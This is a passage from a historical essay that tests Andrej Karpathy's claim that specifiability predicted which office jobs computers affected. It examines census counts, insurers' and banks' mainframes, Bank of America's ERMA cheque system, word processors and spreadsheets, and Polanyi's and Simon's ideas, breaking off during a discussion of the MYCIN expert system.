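# Specifiable work and the automation of offices in the 1980s: what it predicts about language models and jobs

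## What is the claim about specifiable work?

A piece of work is specifiable to the extent that someone can write it out in advance as explicit rules for a machine to follow. In the computer's first decades, a programmer had to supply every rule the machine followed, so it is natural to suppose that specifiability determined which office work computers took over. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy supposed this in November 2025, as a step in an argument about which jobs artificial intelligence will change most.

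The claim comes from *Verifiability*, a short blog post by Andrej Karpathy that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, later directed AI at Tesla, and joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine forecasting, around 1980, how computing would affect the job market. He writes that the most predictive feature of a "task/job" would have been specifiability, meaning whether the worker was "mechanically transforming information" by a rote procedure that is easy to state. His examples are typing, bookkeeping and "human calculators" (people who did arithmetic for a living). For AI he proposes a different test, verifiability, which is roughly how easily one can check the result of an attempt at the task.

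Karpathy's remark about the 1980s is two sentences long and offers no data, which is normal for a blog post. But his argument about AI is plausible partly because of that history. If one property of tasks predicted what computers would do to jobs, it makes sense to look for the property that will do the same for AI. If it predicted only what computers could do, and not what happened to jobs, then its successor may have the same limitation. The history therefore needs to be checked against counts of workers, economists' studies of where computers spread, and forecasts made at the time.

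### Programs, tasks and occupations

In 1980, a program meant a list of instructions that a person wrote and a computer carried out exactly. Karpathy's earlier essay *Software 2.0* describes this older kind of software as "explicit instructions to the computer written by a programmer".

Working out a weekly wage shows what such instructions look like. Suppose a clerk has a time card with the hours worked, *h*, and a pay rate, *r*, and the firm pays time and a half beyond 40 hours. The rule has two branches:

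- if *h* is 40 or less, the wage is *r* × *h*;
- if *h* is more than 40, the wage is 40 × *r* + 1.5 × *r* × (*h* − 40).

At $6 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, a worker with 44 hours on the card earns $240 plus $36, or $276. Anyone who follows the rule gets the same answer without knowing anything else about the worker or the firm. This is about as specifiable as work gets. Deciding whether to believe a worker who swears that the time clock jammed on Tuesday is much harder to specify, and an experienced clerk may do it well without being able to write down how.

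Working out the wage is a task, a unit of work that produces some output. Payroll clerk is an occupation, a type of job that combines several tasks and that statistical offices use to count workers. A payroll clerk may also chase missing time cards, file the old ones and deal with complaints. Karpathy joins the two words with a slash, which causes much of the difficulty in judging the claim.

Task automation means that a machine does a task that a person did before, whatever happens to the number of jobs. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a study of American office jobs for the Upjohn Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Michigan, is one of the better records of how the question looked at the time. Hunt and Hunt begin with nearly this definition, which they take from manufacturing, then widen it to cover any technological change that makes clerical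 workers more productive. Their example is the word processor. The operator still has to press every key, so the machine has not taken over the typing, but it may save enough effort that an office needs fewer people to produce the same letters.

Typing, one of Karpathy's own examples, is a slightly awkward case. Typing up a handwritten draft includes reading the handwriting, and in the mid-1980s Hunt and Hunt still listed text input by voice or optical scanner among the goals of office technology. Word processors took over storing, correcting and reprinting text that somebody had already keyed in. Whether typing counts as specifiable therefore depends on which part of it is meant, and the same is probably true of most tasks that have a single name in a job advertisement.

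### Computers and clerks before 1980

Companies began using computers for office work in the 1950s. These were mainframes, large and expensive machines that served a whole organisation from a central data-processing department. In the trade association figures that Hunt and Hunt reprint, a mainframe is any computer that cost $250,000 or more. American customers bought 1,790 of them in 1960 and 9,900 in 1980.

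By 1980 a second kind of computer, the microcomputer, was spreading. The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, had made it possible to build a computer that fit on a desk and cost between $1,000 and $20,000. Sales of microcomputers went from 5,100 in 1975 to 250,500 in 1980 and 2.14 million in 1984. Hunt and Hunt say the reliability of these figures is unknown, and nobody knows how many of the machines went to homes, but sales clearly rose. A forecaster in 1980 could learn from more than two decades of mainframes but had seen only the first few years of desktop computers.

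Clerical employment grew in those decades. Clerical work is office work with records, messages and transactions, such as bookkeeping, filing, typing or serving at a bank counter. Hunt and Hunt estimate that just under one in ten American workers did it in 1940 and one in five in 1980. The number of clerical workers rose from 6.9 million in 1950 to 19.1 million in 1980. The share who were women rose from just over 60 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, which is one reason why the prospect of office automation worried people who studied women's employment. Clerical employment kept growing after mainframes arrived in the 1960s, although some observers at the time predicted dire consequences for clerks.

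This growth is not a direct test of Karpathy's claim, because clerical work is not always specifiable. The Census Bureau's clerical group included bill collectors, insurance adjusters, dispatchers and teachers' aides as well as bookkeepers and typists. The number of teachers' aides alone grew from about 6,000 in 1950 to over 200,000 in 1980, and minding a classroom is not a rote procedure. The clerical share also depends on how jobs are classified. The figure of one in five uses the 1970 classification, which counts 1.65 million cashiers as clerical. The 1980 census moved cashiers to sales, and under its definitions the share was about 17 per cent.

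The share has fallen a good deal since, so whether computers shrank office work depends heavily on the year in which the count ends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts office and administrative support at 11.4 per cent of American jobs, still the largest of the 22 groups. The definitions do not exactly match those of the older series, but the drop looks too large for that to explain all of it. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the bureau expects the group to lose another 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation and AI.

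### Three claims in one

Karpathy's remark is easier to test once one separates three things that it runs together.

- **Capability:** the tasks that computers could do were the specifiable ones.
- **Timing:** machines took over specifiable tasks earlier than other tasks.
- **Jobs:** the occupations built from specifiable tasks shrank.

Karpathy comes close to stating the claim about capability when he writes that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", where Software 1.0 is his name for programs that people write by hand. The claim about timing takes only a small further inference. He never writes that employment in these jobs fell, and an "impact" on the job market could also mean lower pay or different duties. Still, a fall in employment is the natural reading, because that is what would have mattered to someone deciding in 1980 whether to train as a bookkeeper, and it is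 what most people now want to know about AI.

The claim about timing could fail even if the claim about capability is correct. One reason is that automation may cost too much. A firm with a dozen employees in 1965 had a specifiable payroll but no good reason to spend $250,000 on a machine to calculate it. Another reason is that some machines replace people without following written rules for the task. Stenography was among the fastest occupations to decline, although its central skill was well beyond the computers of the day. Hunt and Hunt count 429,424 stenographers in 1950 and 91,593 in 1980. They attribute the decline to dictation equipment and executives' growing willingness to use it. The amount of dictation seems, if anything, to have increased, but tape recorders made shorthand unnecessary, so no programmer had to specify how to produce it from speech.

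The step from tasks to jobs is even larger. Imagine an office where ten payroll clerks spend half their time calculating wages, and a computer takes over all of the arithmetic. The same payroll now needs five clerks. If nothing else changes, five jobs are surplus, although the office may not have to dismiss anyone if enough clerks leave by choice. But other things usually do change. The company may double its workforce, or its managers may start asking for weekly labour costs by department because they can now get them. Either could bring the office back to ten clerks even though the computer does all the arithmetic, so the claim about jobs can be false when the claim about capability is true.

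Hunt and Hunt point out that output is rarely fixed, and that productivity gains can also go toward better quality. Many organisations that bought word processors, for example, became less tolerant of typing errors in routine letters.

Something like this seems to have happened to real payroll clerks. Their number more than tripled, from 65,697 in 1950 to 218,387 in 1980, while total employment grew by about 71 per cent. Bookkeepers, one of Karpathy's three examples, increased from 744,053 to 1,804,374. Mainframes entered offices during these years. These figures appear to count against the claim about jobs for the whole period that an observer in 1980 could have looked back on.

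That doesn't refute the claim. Hunt and Hunt had to convert the census counts from one job classification to another, and they say they cannot tell how accurate the results are, although it is hard to believe the error was large enough to hide a decline in bookkeepers. A more serious problem is that the counts don't show how many bookkeepers there would have been without computers. A growing economy might have needed three million.

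Calling specifiability "most predictive" also compares it with other features. Specifiability could be a weak guide to the fate of an occupation and still beat every other feature, or it could be a decent guide and lose to another, such as the growth of the industry that employs the workers. Hunt and Hunt name general economic growth and the uneven growth of industries as causes of change in an occupation's numbers, separate from technology. A fair test has to compare specifiability with factors like these.

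The word "shrank" can refer to the number of workers in an occupation or to their share of all workers, and a prediction that an occupation will shrink can be right by one measure and wrong by the other. Bookkeepers made up 1.3 per cent of American workers in 1950, 2.1 per cent in 1970 and 1.8 per cent in 1980. Their share fell during the 1970s, but their number rose by about 170,000.

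## Which office and calculating work did computers take over first?

Large organisations computerised their bulk arithmetic and record-keeping first, mostly between the mid-1950s and the 1970s. Payroll, billing, insurance accounts and airline bookings were running on mainframes well before 1980. Punched-card machines had taken over parts of this work decades earlier, and before that people had done it by hand from written instructions. In the 1980s, cheaper machines mainly allowed small firms and individual office workers to computerise the same kinds of work. A forecast in 1980 that computers would take over specifiable work would therefore have described, at least for big companies, something that had been happening for a generation.

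### Human computers and punched cards

The word "computer" meant a person who did calculations before it meant a machine, and laboratories and statistical offices employed rooms full of them. The Mathematical Tables Project, a work-relief scheme that began in New York in 1938, employed several hundred people, many of whom knew little mathematics. A few mathematicians broke each calculation into simple operations and wrote the steps on worksheets, which the others filled in. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, set up a pool of women computers at its Langley laboratory in Virginia in 1935. They read measurements from wind-tunnel tests, worked them through formulas on desk calculators and plotted the results.

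These are the clearest cases of Karpathy's "human calculators", because people had written out the rules before any electronic machine could follow them. Electronic computers took over the arithmetic at Langley during the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers still chose the equations, but someone now had to turn them into programs, and some of the women who had worked as computers took up that work.

Businesses began mechanising rote work earlier. In *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, the historian JoAnne Yates (1993) follows life insurers from the 1890s to the 1950s. They make a good test case because they manufacture nothing. A large insurer might have more than a million policies in force, each lasting for decades, and its main routine job was to keep accurate records and send out bills.

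Insurers took up punched cards soon after the American census of 1890 showed that they worked. A clerk punched holes in fixed positions on a card, where one group of columns might hold the policy number and another the premium. Machines could then sort the cards by any field, count them and add up the amounts. Machines that printed numbers arrived between about 1915 and 1920, and by the end of the 1920s they could also print names. By the early 1950s, according to Yates, a small but growing number of insurers were printing their regular premium bills from cards.

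Each of these machines did one step at a time, and people carried the cards from one to the next. So the big insurers had divided much of their clerical work into steps a machine could do before any of them bought a computer. The computer's main advantage was that it could run many steps in succession without anyone moving the cards in between.

### The first office computers

Historians usually credit J. Lyons and Company, a British catering firm with a chain of teashops, with running the first routine business job on an electronic computer. Lyons built its own machine, LEO, and began using it in November 1951 to work out the weekly value of its bakeries' output. LEO took on payroll in 1954 and also came to handle the teashops' daily orders. Each shop had a standing order. The manageress still estimated what her customers would want and telephoned any changes to an operator, who punched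 them onto cards during the call. The computer then worked out what the bakeries had to make and deliver.

In the United States, the first eight Univacs, the large computers that Remington Rand sold, went to government agencies, universities and the company's own demonstration centre. Six of the next eight, all delivered in 1954, went to businesses, including two life insurers. One was Metropolitan Life, the largest insurer in the world, which had been chronically short of clerks since before the Second World War.

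Metropolitan Life gave its first Univac statistical work for its financial reports, although other work employed more clerks. Its staff had helped write a 1952 study for the Society of Actuaries, the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, which concluded that the main savings would come from premium billing. Yates found that the company chose statistical work partly because a delay there would not affect policyholders if the machine proved unreliable. That work already used punched-card equipment that cost $225,000 a year to rent. The company expected savings on equipment and clerks to pay for the computer in four years, and it reduced surplus staff through attrition and reassignment, without layoffs.

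The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry* (1966) describes the same order at a large, unnamed life insurer, possibly the same one. The rules for calculating reserves and for billing were both available, so specifiability can't explain why computers took over one several years before the other. The order seems to have depended on how serious a failure would be.

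The bureau's report is the best evidence on what offices did with these machines in the first decade. It is based on questionnaires the bureau sent to insurers in 1963. By then, nine years after the first installations, companies with 80 per cent of the industry's employees had computers. The bureau estimated that about 300 insurers were running about 800 machines.

The median company with a computer had computerised nine of the 22 functions the bureau asked about. Life insurers most often computerised premium billing and premium accounting, followed closely by agents' commissions. Underwriting, the decision whether to insure somebody and on what terms, came last. This is roughly the order we would expect if computers took over the most specifiable work first, because a premium can be worked out from a table, while an underwriter has to weigh up an applicant.

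Some functions near the bottom of the list do not fit this pattern, however. Few life insurers had computerised personnel records or dividend payments to stockholders, although the rules for both are simple. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that some companies did not perform every function (a mutual insurer, for example, ordinarily has no stockholders) and that others had too few transactions of some kinds to justify the expense of programming. A task therefore had to be both specifiable and frequent to go onto a mainframe.

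It is also hard to say how much of the saving came from the computer itself. Before computers, one insurer kept fragments of information about each policy in 14 files, and changing a policy often meant updating all of them. The actuaries' 1952 plan replaced ten kinds of card or file with three. Yates judges that much of the improvement came from this consolidation, which a company could in principle have done with punched cards. Franklin Life, a medium-sized insurer that bought a Univac in 1954, went further and merged twelve files into two. It had about one per cent as many policies as Metropolitan Life, so it could only justify the machine by giving it many different jobs.

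Looking up a single policy is very specifiable work that needs no judgement, but computers were still too slow at it. The actuaries had hoped for an electronic file in which a clerk could look up any policy. They rejected the idea because a computer had to search a magnetic tape from one end to the other for each enquiry. They also doubted that courts and state insurance departments would accept records that nobody could see.

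Airlines needed to look up individual records quickly, because an agent had to know whether a seat was free while the customer waited. By the early 1960s, magnetic drums and disks let a computer go straight to a single record. American Airlines and IBM used them to build SABRE, a reservation system that was fully working by 1964. It kept count of the free seats on each flight and stored passengers' details, work that had involved cards, telephone calls and a lot of checking. Agents still asked customers what they wanted, but now typed the booking into a terminal.

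Hunt and Hunt count 76,994 ticket, station and express agents in 1960 and 152,841 in 1980. They attribute the increase to growth in travel, which more than offset the savings from automation.

### Keypunching, filing and other new work

Computers of this period could not read an ordinary form, so an operator had to copy the figures onto cards with a keypunch, a keyboard machine that punched the holes. A second operator often retyped everything on a verifier, a machine that caught any differences. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 206 insurers with computers employed 15,238 people in their computer units. Keypunch and verifier operators made up 37 per cent of them, and all but 32 of these 5,631 operators were women. Planners, systems analysts and programmers made up about 22 per cent, and 85 per cent of them were men.

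Keypunching is a difficult case for Karpathy's rule because it was rote work for a person but hard to specify for a machine. The bureau calls it highly repetitive and routine, yet computers created far more of it than they removed. Copying a number is simple once you have recognised it, but nobody could yet write rules that would let a machine read the varied handwriting and layouts on ordinary business paper.

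A few insurers got round the problem by having their computers print premium bills that an optical scanner could read. Policyholders sent part of the bill back with the payment. Two companies scanned about 10,000 of these stubs a day, and two scanner operators did work that had needed a group of keypunchers. But only eight of the insurers surveyed had such scanners in mid-1963.

The census counts that Hunt and Hunt put on a common basis show how much machine-tending work the computer brought with it:

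| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keypunch operators | 75,091 | 169,000 | 290,119 | 382,118 |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 868 | 2,023 | 124,684 | 391,909 |
| Tabulating-machine operators | 9,725 | 26,937 | 8,685 | 3,345 |
| Calculating-machine operators | 19,176 | 38,903 | 37,153 | 17,881 |
| Bookkeeping- and billing-machine operators | 26,610 | 53,914 | 67,341 | 37,200 |
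| Billing clerks | 32,357 | 45,254 | 112,876 | 117,943 |
| File clerks | 118,211 | 152,160 | 382,578 | 316,419 |

Between 1960 and 1980, the three occupations that operated older office machines lost about 61,000 jobs, while the two that served computers gained about 603,000. These counts can't show how many clerks companies would have hired without computers, but they suggest that many of the people computers displaced most directly had been operating the previous generation of machines. The insurance survey supports this. About seven in ten computer installations reported a fall in the number of tabulating-machine operators, and slightly more than half reported a fall in calculating-machine operators. The number of clerks who kept routine records by hand also fell in two-thirds of the companies.

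Insurers' total office staff kept growing after companies finished the initial conversion to computers, but growth slowed from 4.2 to 2.4 per cent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found no such slowdown at companies that had installed computers more recently, so the effect seems to have taken several years to appear.

More surprisingly, the number of file clerks rose by about 150 per cent in the 1960s, when mainframes were spreading fastest, while all clerical work grew by 45 per cent. Filing means putting records in order by a stated rule and finding them again, so computers ought to have taken it over early. The number of billing clerks increased at about the same rate, although billing was the most popular use of computers in life insurance.

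Hunt and Hunt write that computers had created "a veritable mountain of paper reports" and that offices needed more and more clerks to deal with it. This could plausibly explain the boom in filing, since managers tend to ask for more reports when a machine can print one in minutes. But they offer no direct evidence that the new file clerks were handling computer output, and many of the clerks probably worked in offices that had no computer. The decline in file clerks is much less well established than the boom. The census shows a 17 per cent fall during the 1970s, but an annual household survey shows almost no change between 1972 and 1978.

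Data entry continued after punched cards fell out of use. The National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), a panel report on technology and women's employment, lists keypunch operators among the occupations that recent technology had made obsolete. There had been 382,118 of them in 1980. It seems unlikely that so much typing vanished. Operators increasingly keyed the same sort of figures at a terminal that recorded them on tape or disk, and employers called this work data entry. The report lists data-entry clerks separately, as an occupation whose growth had slowed.

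*Workers Face Office Automation* (1981), an article in *Science for the People* by the campaigning association Working Women, goes further. It argues that interchangeable data-entry operators were taking over the jobs of file clerks, bookkeepers and bank tellers as well as those of keypunchers. It cites a federal study from the 1960s in which 70 per cent of the new automated jobs at a large bank were low-rated. One bank is weak evidence for the whole economy, and Working Women was arguing for a cause, but the staffing of insurers' computer units also suggests that much of the new work was low-level keying.

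### Word processors, spreadsheets and small firms' accounts

The word processor began as a typewriter that could store text. IBM's 1964 model recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape, so a typist could correct a letter and have the machine retype it. Versions with screens spread through large offices in the second half of the 1970s. Both kinds saved typists from retyping whole pages, but someone still had to decide whether to correct the boss's grammar. Some companies set up word-processing centres, where operators transcribed dictation all day. Hunt and Hunt note that these operators did essentially the same work as stenographers, and the change of title may exaggerate the decline in stenography.

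Nobody seems to have had a good measure of the time saved. Science for the People reports studies in which typing speed rose by 50 to 150 per cent, and vendors' claims that document output could rise by as much as 500 per cent. The gain must have depended heavily on how often an office revised its documents, since a contract that went through six drafts would benefit far more than a letter typed once.

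The spreadsheet arrived in 1979 with VisiCalc, a program by Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston for the Apple II microcomputer. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that hold labels, numbers or formulas. Suppose a manager changes the hourly wage in a budget that has a column for each month. On paper, somebody has to recalculate twelve wage bills, twelve monthly totals and the total for the year. The spreadsheet recalculates all 25 figures at once, because the user has already entered the formulas that connect them.

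This arithmetic was as specifiable in 1960 as in 1979, but a budget that a manager might use for a week was rarely worth a programmer's time. VisiCalc let the person with the problem write the rules, so small and short-lived calculations became worth automating. People still had to decide what belonged in the budget and guess next year's sales, and now they also had to build and check models. Hunt and Hunt suggest that spreadsheets and database programs might have contributed to a decline in statistical clerks that began in 1980, but say they have no way to connect the two.

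Accounting packages for microcomputers also went on sale in the late 1970s and spread in the 1980s. They posted each sale or payment to the right accounts, added up the balances and printed invoices and statements. The bookkeeper still had to decide what a payment was for, type it in and find out why the bank's figure differed from the one in the accounts. Large companies had been doing this kind of posting by machine for twenty years or more, but it was new to a plumber's office or a small shop. Hunt and Hunt report that the number of bookkeepers grew briefly in the late 1970s and then levelled off, and they consider microcomputer accounting a plausible reason.

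The cases so far, in order of the machines that took over the work:

| Work | Machine and date | What the machine took over | What people still did | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance records and statistics | Punched-card machines, from 1890 | Sorting, counting, adding; later printing | Filling in forms, moving cards between machines | Keypunching, tabulating-machine operation |
| Scientific calculation | Electronic computers, 1950s and 1960s | Arithmetic from worksheets | Choosing equations, interpreting results | Programming |
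| Bakery accounts, payroll and teashop orders | LEO, from 1951 | Valuing output, calculating wages, totalling orders | Estimating demand, reporting changes | Programming, punching in changes |
| Insurance billing and accounts | Univac, IBM 650 and other mainframes, from 1954 | Calculating and printing bills, updating accounts | Underwriting, dealing with exceptions | Keypunching, computer operation, systems analysis |
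| Airline reservations | SABRE, fully working by 1964 | Counting seats, storing and finding bookings | Talking to customers | Keying bookings at terminals |
| Letters and documents | Word processors, from 1964, mainly 1970s | Storing, correcting and reprinting text | Composing and first keying | Work in word-processing centres |
| Budgets and estimates | Spreadsheets, from 1979 | Recalculating linked figures | Choosing assumptions and formulas | Building and checking models |
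| Small firms' bookkeeping | Microcomputer packages, late 1970s and 1980s | Posting, totalling, printing statements | Classifying payments, resolving differences | Data entry and looking after the software |

### How much was left in 1980?

No survey measured how much specifiable office work computers had taken over by 1980, but sales figures allow a rough guess. The figures that Hunt and Hunt reprint add up to about 140,000 mainframes sold in the United States from 1960 to 1979, along with about 145,000 minicomputers, mid-sized machines that cost between $20,000 and $250,000. The Science for the People article quotes an estimate that the country had 3.5 million offices, of which 1.5 million were large enough for some form of automation. Even if all these machines had still been running at the end of 1979, each in a different office, only about 8 per cent of all offices would have had one.

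That badly understates the share of the work. The offices with computers were much larger than average, and one machine at a headquarters could do the accounts for hundreds of branches. In insurance, the small companies without computers employed less than 15 per cent of the industry's workers as early as 1963. Banks also adopted computers quickly. In the 1960s, the US Department of Labor found that computers let banks handle the same volume of work with 40 to 50 per cent less labour, according to Science for the People. By 1980, computers probably did a large part of the high-volume, specifiable work in big organisations, but not much of it in small ones.

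Computers became far cheaper. In the mid-1950s, the IBM 650, which was popular among insurers because it was small and cheap, rented for at least $3,250 a month, or $39,000 a year. By the early 1980s, a firm could buy a microcomputer outright for less than a year of that rent, even though general prices had risen severalfold. Americans bought about 365,000 microcomputers for homes and offices from 1975 to 1979, and about 4.8 million in the next five years.

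Observers in the mid-1980s described office automation as still under way. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, put about 45 per cent of American workers in offices and wrote that computers were rapidly automating their work. It expected cheaper processing to lead organisations to collect more kinds of information, as well as to handle the existing kinds with less labour. In its preface, the National Research Council panel dated the rapid introduction of new technology into clerical work to the previous five years, which would put the start around 1981. In its conclusions, the panel referred to the last ten years. Both dates make sense only for microprocessors and terminals on desks, not for mainframes.

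Karpathy's three examples were at very different stages of automation in 1980. The rooms of human calculators had mostly gone. Fewer than 18,000 people still worked under the nearest census title, calculating-machine operator, so a forecaster who named this job would have been describing a change that had mostly happened already. Large companies were well into automating their bookkeeping, and small ones were about to begin. Typing had the furthest to go. Even in late 1982, according to a survey that Hunt and Hunt cite, only about a quarter of secretaries may have had direct access to a word processor, and about a sixth to a personal computer in the office.

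## Why did computers need explicit rules?

Before a computer could do a task, somebody had to work out every step, including what to do in awkward cases. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the labour economist David Autor describes programming as a kind of simulation. When a computer runs a company's payroll, it simulates work that clerks used to do by nearly the same procedure. So programmers can't automate a procedure that nobody can describe.

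### A payroll and a scrawled cheque

A few more lines turn the earlier wage rule, which pays time and a half after 40 hours, into a small payroll program. Its tax bands are invented.

1. Read the worker's hours and hourly rate.
2. If the hours are missing or come to more than 80, print the worker's name on a list for the payroll clerk and go on to the next worker.
3. Work out gross pay with the wage rule.
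4. Take no tax on the first $100 of gross pay, 20 per cent of anything between $100 and $250, and 30 per cent of anything above $250.
5. Print a cheque for what is left.

The worker with 44 hours at $6 an hour earns $276 before tax. The tax is $30 on the middle band and $7.80 on the last $26, so the cheque is for $238.20. A person who had never heard of income tax could follow these lines and get the same answer.

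Line 2 only detects the missing time card and passes the case to a clerk to resolve. This let a company automate most of its payroll without specifying everything a payroll clerk knew. It works as long as the rules can detect unusual cases. If someone types 45 hours instead of 54, the program will pay the wrong wage without putting anything on the list.

Now suppose that a Mr Brown has written a cheque for $19.00 by hand, and a machine has to read the amount. A scanner can turn the paper into a grid of light and dark dots. The programmer needs rules that turn the dots into digits, and might start with these:

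- A single upright stroke is a 1.
- A closed loop with a stroke running down from its right side is a 9.
- A closed loop with nothing attached is a 0.

These rules may well read a neat cheque correctly. But if Brown is in a hurry and leaves the loop of the 9 open at the top, it looks like a 4, and the program reads $19.00 as $14.00. The programmer can accept loops with a small gap, say up to a fifth of their width, but then the program reads another customer's narrow 4 as a 9. Some people put a flag at the top of a 1, which makes it look like a 7, so $19.00 is read as $79.00. A rule about the length of the flag will suit some customers and not others. Digits also touch each other, and a signature or a rubber stamp may run through them.

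Fixes to the rules for reading handwritten digits keep causing new errors because the same shape can be a 4 in one person's handwriting and a 9 in another's. A bank clerk decides which it is by looking at the other digits and at the amount in words. A clerk can follow the instruction "see how this person writes", but a programmer has to specify what to compare and how much each difference should count. Sending doubtful cases to a person doesn't solve this either, because the program may read a badly closed 9 as a clear 4 and not flag it.

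*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) bases its economic model of computers and work on the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. It defines a task as routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules". How often a person does the task doesn't matter, so reading a scrawled cheque, one of the paper's examples, is nonroutine even for a clerk who reads a thousand a day, and working out a tax bill is routine even for someone who does it once a year.

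If "routine" means programmable, then part of Karpathy's claim, that computers took over routine tasks, is true by definition. The claim is a prediction only if people can tell in advance which tasks are programmable, and this is harder than it sounds. Most adults would say that reading "$19.00" is easier than calculating tax in three bands, but the tax calculation is easier to program.

### Polanyi and Simon

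The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was driving, a skill that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. Autor called the obstacle this creates for programmers "Polanyi's paradox" and added examples such as breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl and identifying a bird from a glimpse. People do these things easily, but nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down.

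Polanyi's remark is about what people can say, so it limits machines only if machines have to get their rules from people. Later programs avoided this limit, including for handwriting, by learning from examples. Machines can also sometimes do a job differently from people. Autor and colleagues mention cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although they can't verify a signature. The customer types in a secret number instead.

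The economist and artificial intelligence researcher Herbert Simon had drawn a related distinction in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which Autor and colleagues call the first treatment of the question they know of. Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, such as reordering stationery. He called a decision nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new and ill-structured, such as whether to open a factory abroad.

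Simon's distinction and Polanyi's point overlap, but they describe different obstacles. The factory decision is hard to program because the company has never faced it before. Bank staff handle the scrawled cheque all day and may have a written procedure for it, but the procedure begins with "read the amount", which helps only someone who can already read. A forecaster who looked for frequent, well-organised work would probably have predicted that the job of reading cheques would soon disappear.

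Simon also observed that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot on an assembly line can fit windscreens without being able to recognise one, if every windscreen arrives in the same position. The rules can be simple because someone has removed the variation they would otherwise have to cover. Office work has many examples, and the best documented is probably the cheque.

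### How Bank of America changed the cheque

In 1950 Bank of America, the largest bank in the world, was struggling to keep its books up to date. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts in an hour, according to *Banking automation*, a history by SRI, the research institute that the bank called in. The bank was gaining 23,000 cheque accounts a month, and branches had to close by 2 p.m. to finish the day's postings. *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and McKenney, 1993) reports that banks also had trouble keeping their bookkeepers.

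A blank cheque at that time had no account number, and anybody could use it. A bookkeeper had to work out from the signature whose money it was and then find the customer in an alphabetical list, which staff had to rearrange whenever someone opened an account. SRI persuaded the bank to number its accounts and print the numbers on the cheques, so that new accounts went at the end of the list. Bookkeepers no longer had to recognise a signature to find an account, and the change required no electronics.

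A machine still had to read the number. SRI considered optical readers, but cancellation stamps and stray marks interfered with them, and people couldn't read the bar codes that some cheques carried. Ken Eldredge, who ran one of SRI's laboratories, invented a set of characters in magnetic ink that both people and machines could read. A machine could read the number even under a rubber stamp, because the stamp's ink wasn't magnetic. Each digit also had one fixed shape and a known place along the bottom of the cheque, so the rules for reading it could be much simpler than rules for handwriting. The bankers' trade association soon made these characters the national standard. Without a standard, each bank could have read only its own cheques, and people often deposit cheques from other banks.

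The computer was called ERMA, for Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting. SRI describes its own prototype as reliable and accurate. Spicer (2023) writes in *ERMA Can Do It!*, a history from the Computer History Museum, that the prototype was never fully reliable and that General Electric, which won the production contract, could reuse little of it. Spicer's account seems more likely to be right, since SRI was writing about its own work and General Electric did design a new machine.

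General Electric delivered the first production system in September 1959 and another 32 in the next two years. By 1961 the systems handled 2.3 million accounts. By 1966 twelve centres served all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches and processed more than 750 million cheques a year. The machines eventually read ten cheques a second, with about one error in 100,000.

People still had to read the handwriting. A period description of the prototype, which the Computer History Museum put online as *ERMA* (2023), follows a cheque for $19.00 from the same Mr Brown. The operator reads the amount, keys in 19.00 and puts the cheque into a slot. The bank could print the account number in advance but not the amount, because the customer had not yet decided it. ERMA therefore automated the sorting and posting of cheques even though no one had solved the problem of reading handwriting by machine.

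Pantelidou's *ERMA*, a study of how the ERMA system affected the bank's buildings and branches, reports that the system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women, and processed 550 accounts a minute. That is about 135 times the speed of one bookkeeper. In the summary, Pantelidou doesn't specify whether the bank dismissed the bookkeepers, moved them to other work or didn't fill their jobs when they left. The machines also created some jobs. SMECC's *GE ERMA*, a technical description on the website of an Arizona computing museum, lists console operators, sorter operators, printer operators and officers who dealt with the branches. The most senior of them trained for six months, starting with seven weeks of programming school. Pantelidou also argues that paperwork had been holding back the bank's expansion. Once ERMA was running, the bank opened 238 more branches, which presumably needed tellers.

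This history suggests that a job's current tasks were not enough to predict its future. By 1960 computers were matching millions of cheques to accounts, although nobody had written rules for recognising signatures. Ten years earlier, a forecaster could reasonably have said that no computer could do this. Whether rules can specify a task depends partly on the form in which the work arrives, and an organisation can change that form if it controls the paper and handles enough of it to justify the effort. The insurers that printed scannable payment stubs did much the same thing. A forecaster therefore needed to consider how else people might organise a task, as well as how they did it at the time.

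### Writing down what experts know

Banks could make cheque processing easier to automate by redesigning the cheques, but doctors can't change the patients they see in the same way. Expert systems, which companies eagerly adopted in the 1980s, were an attempt to specify professional work as it was, by writing down the rules that specialists seemed to follow.

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account from inside the project, describes its two main parts. The knowledge base was a store of rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence for C". The inference engine was a program that selected which rules to try, mostly by working backwards from a goal. In a much simplified case, the goal might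 be to decide whether to recommend drugs against tuberculosis. MYCIN would find a rule that recommends them if there is evidence of tuberculous meningitis. It would then find a rule for establishing this, which depends on how long the patient has been ill. No rule could supply that fact, so the program would prompt the doctor for it.

The physicians on the project were not used to analyzing their own reasoning and couldn't simply list what they knew. The researchers discussed difficult cases with them, turned their explanations into rules, and quickly showed them the program's conclusions. This process became known as knowledge engineering.

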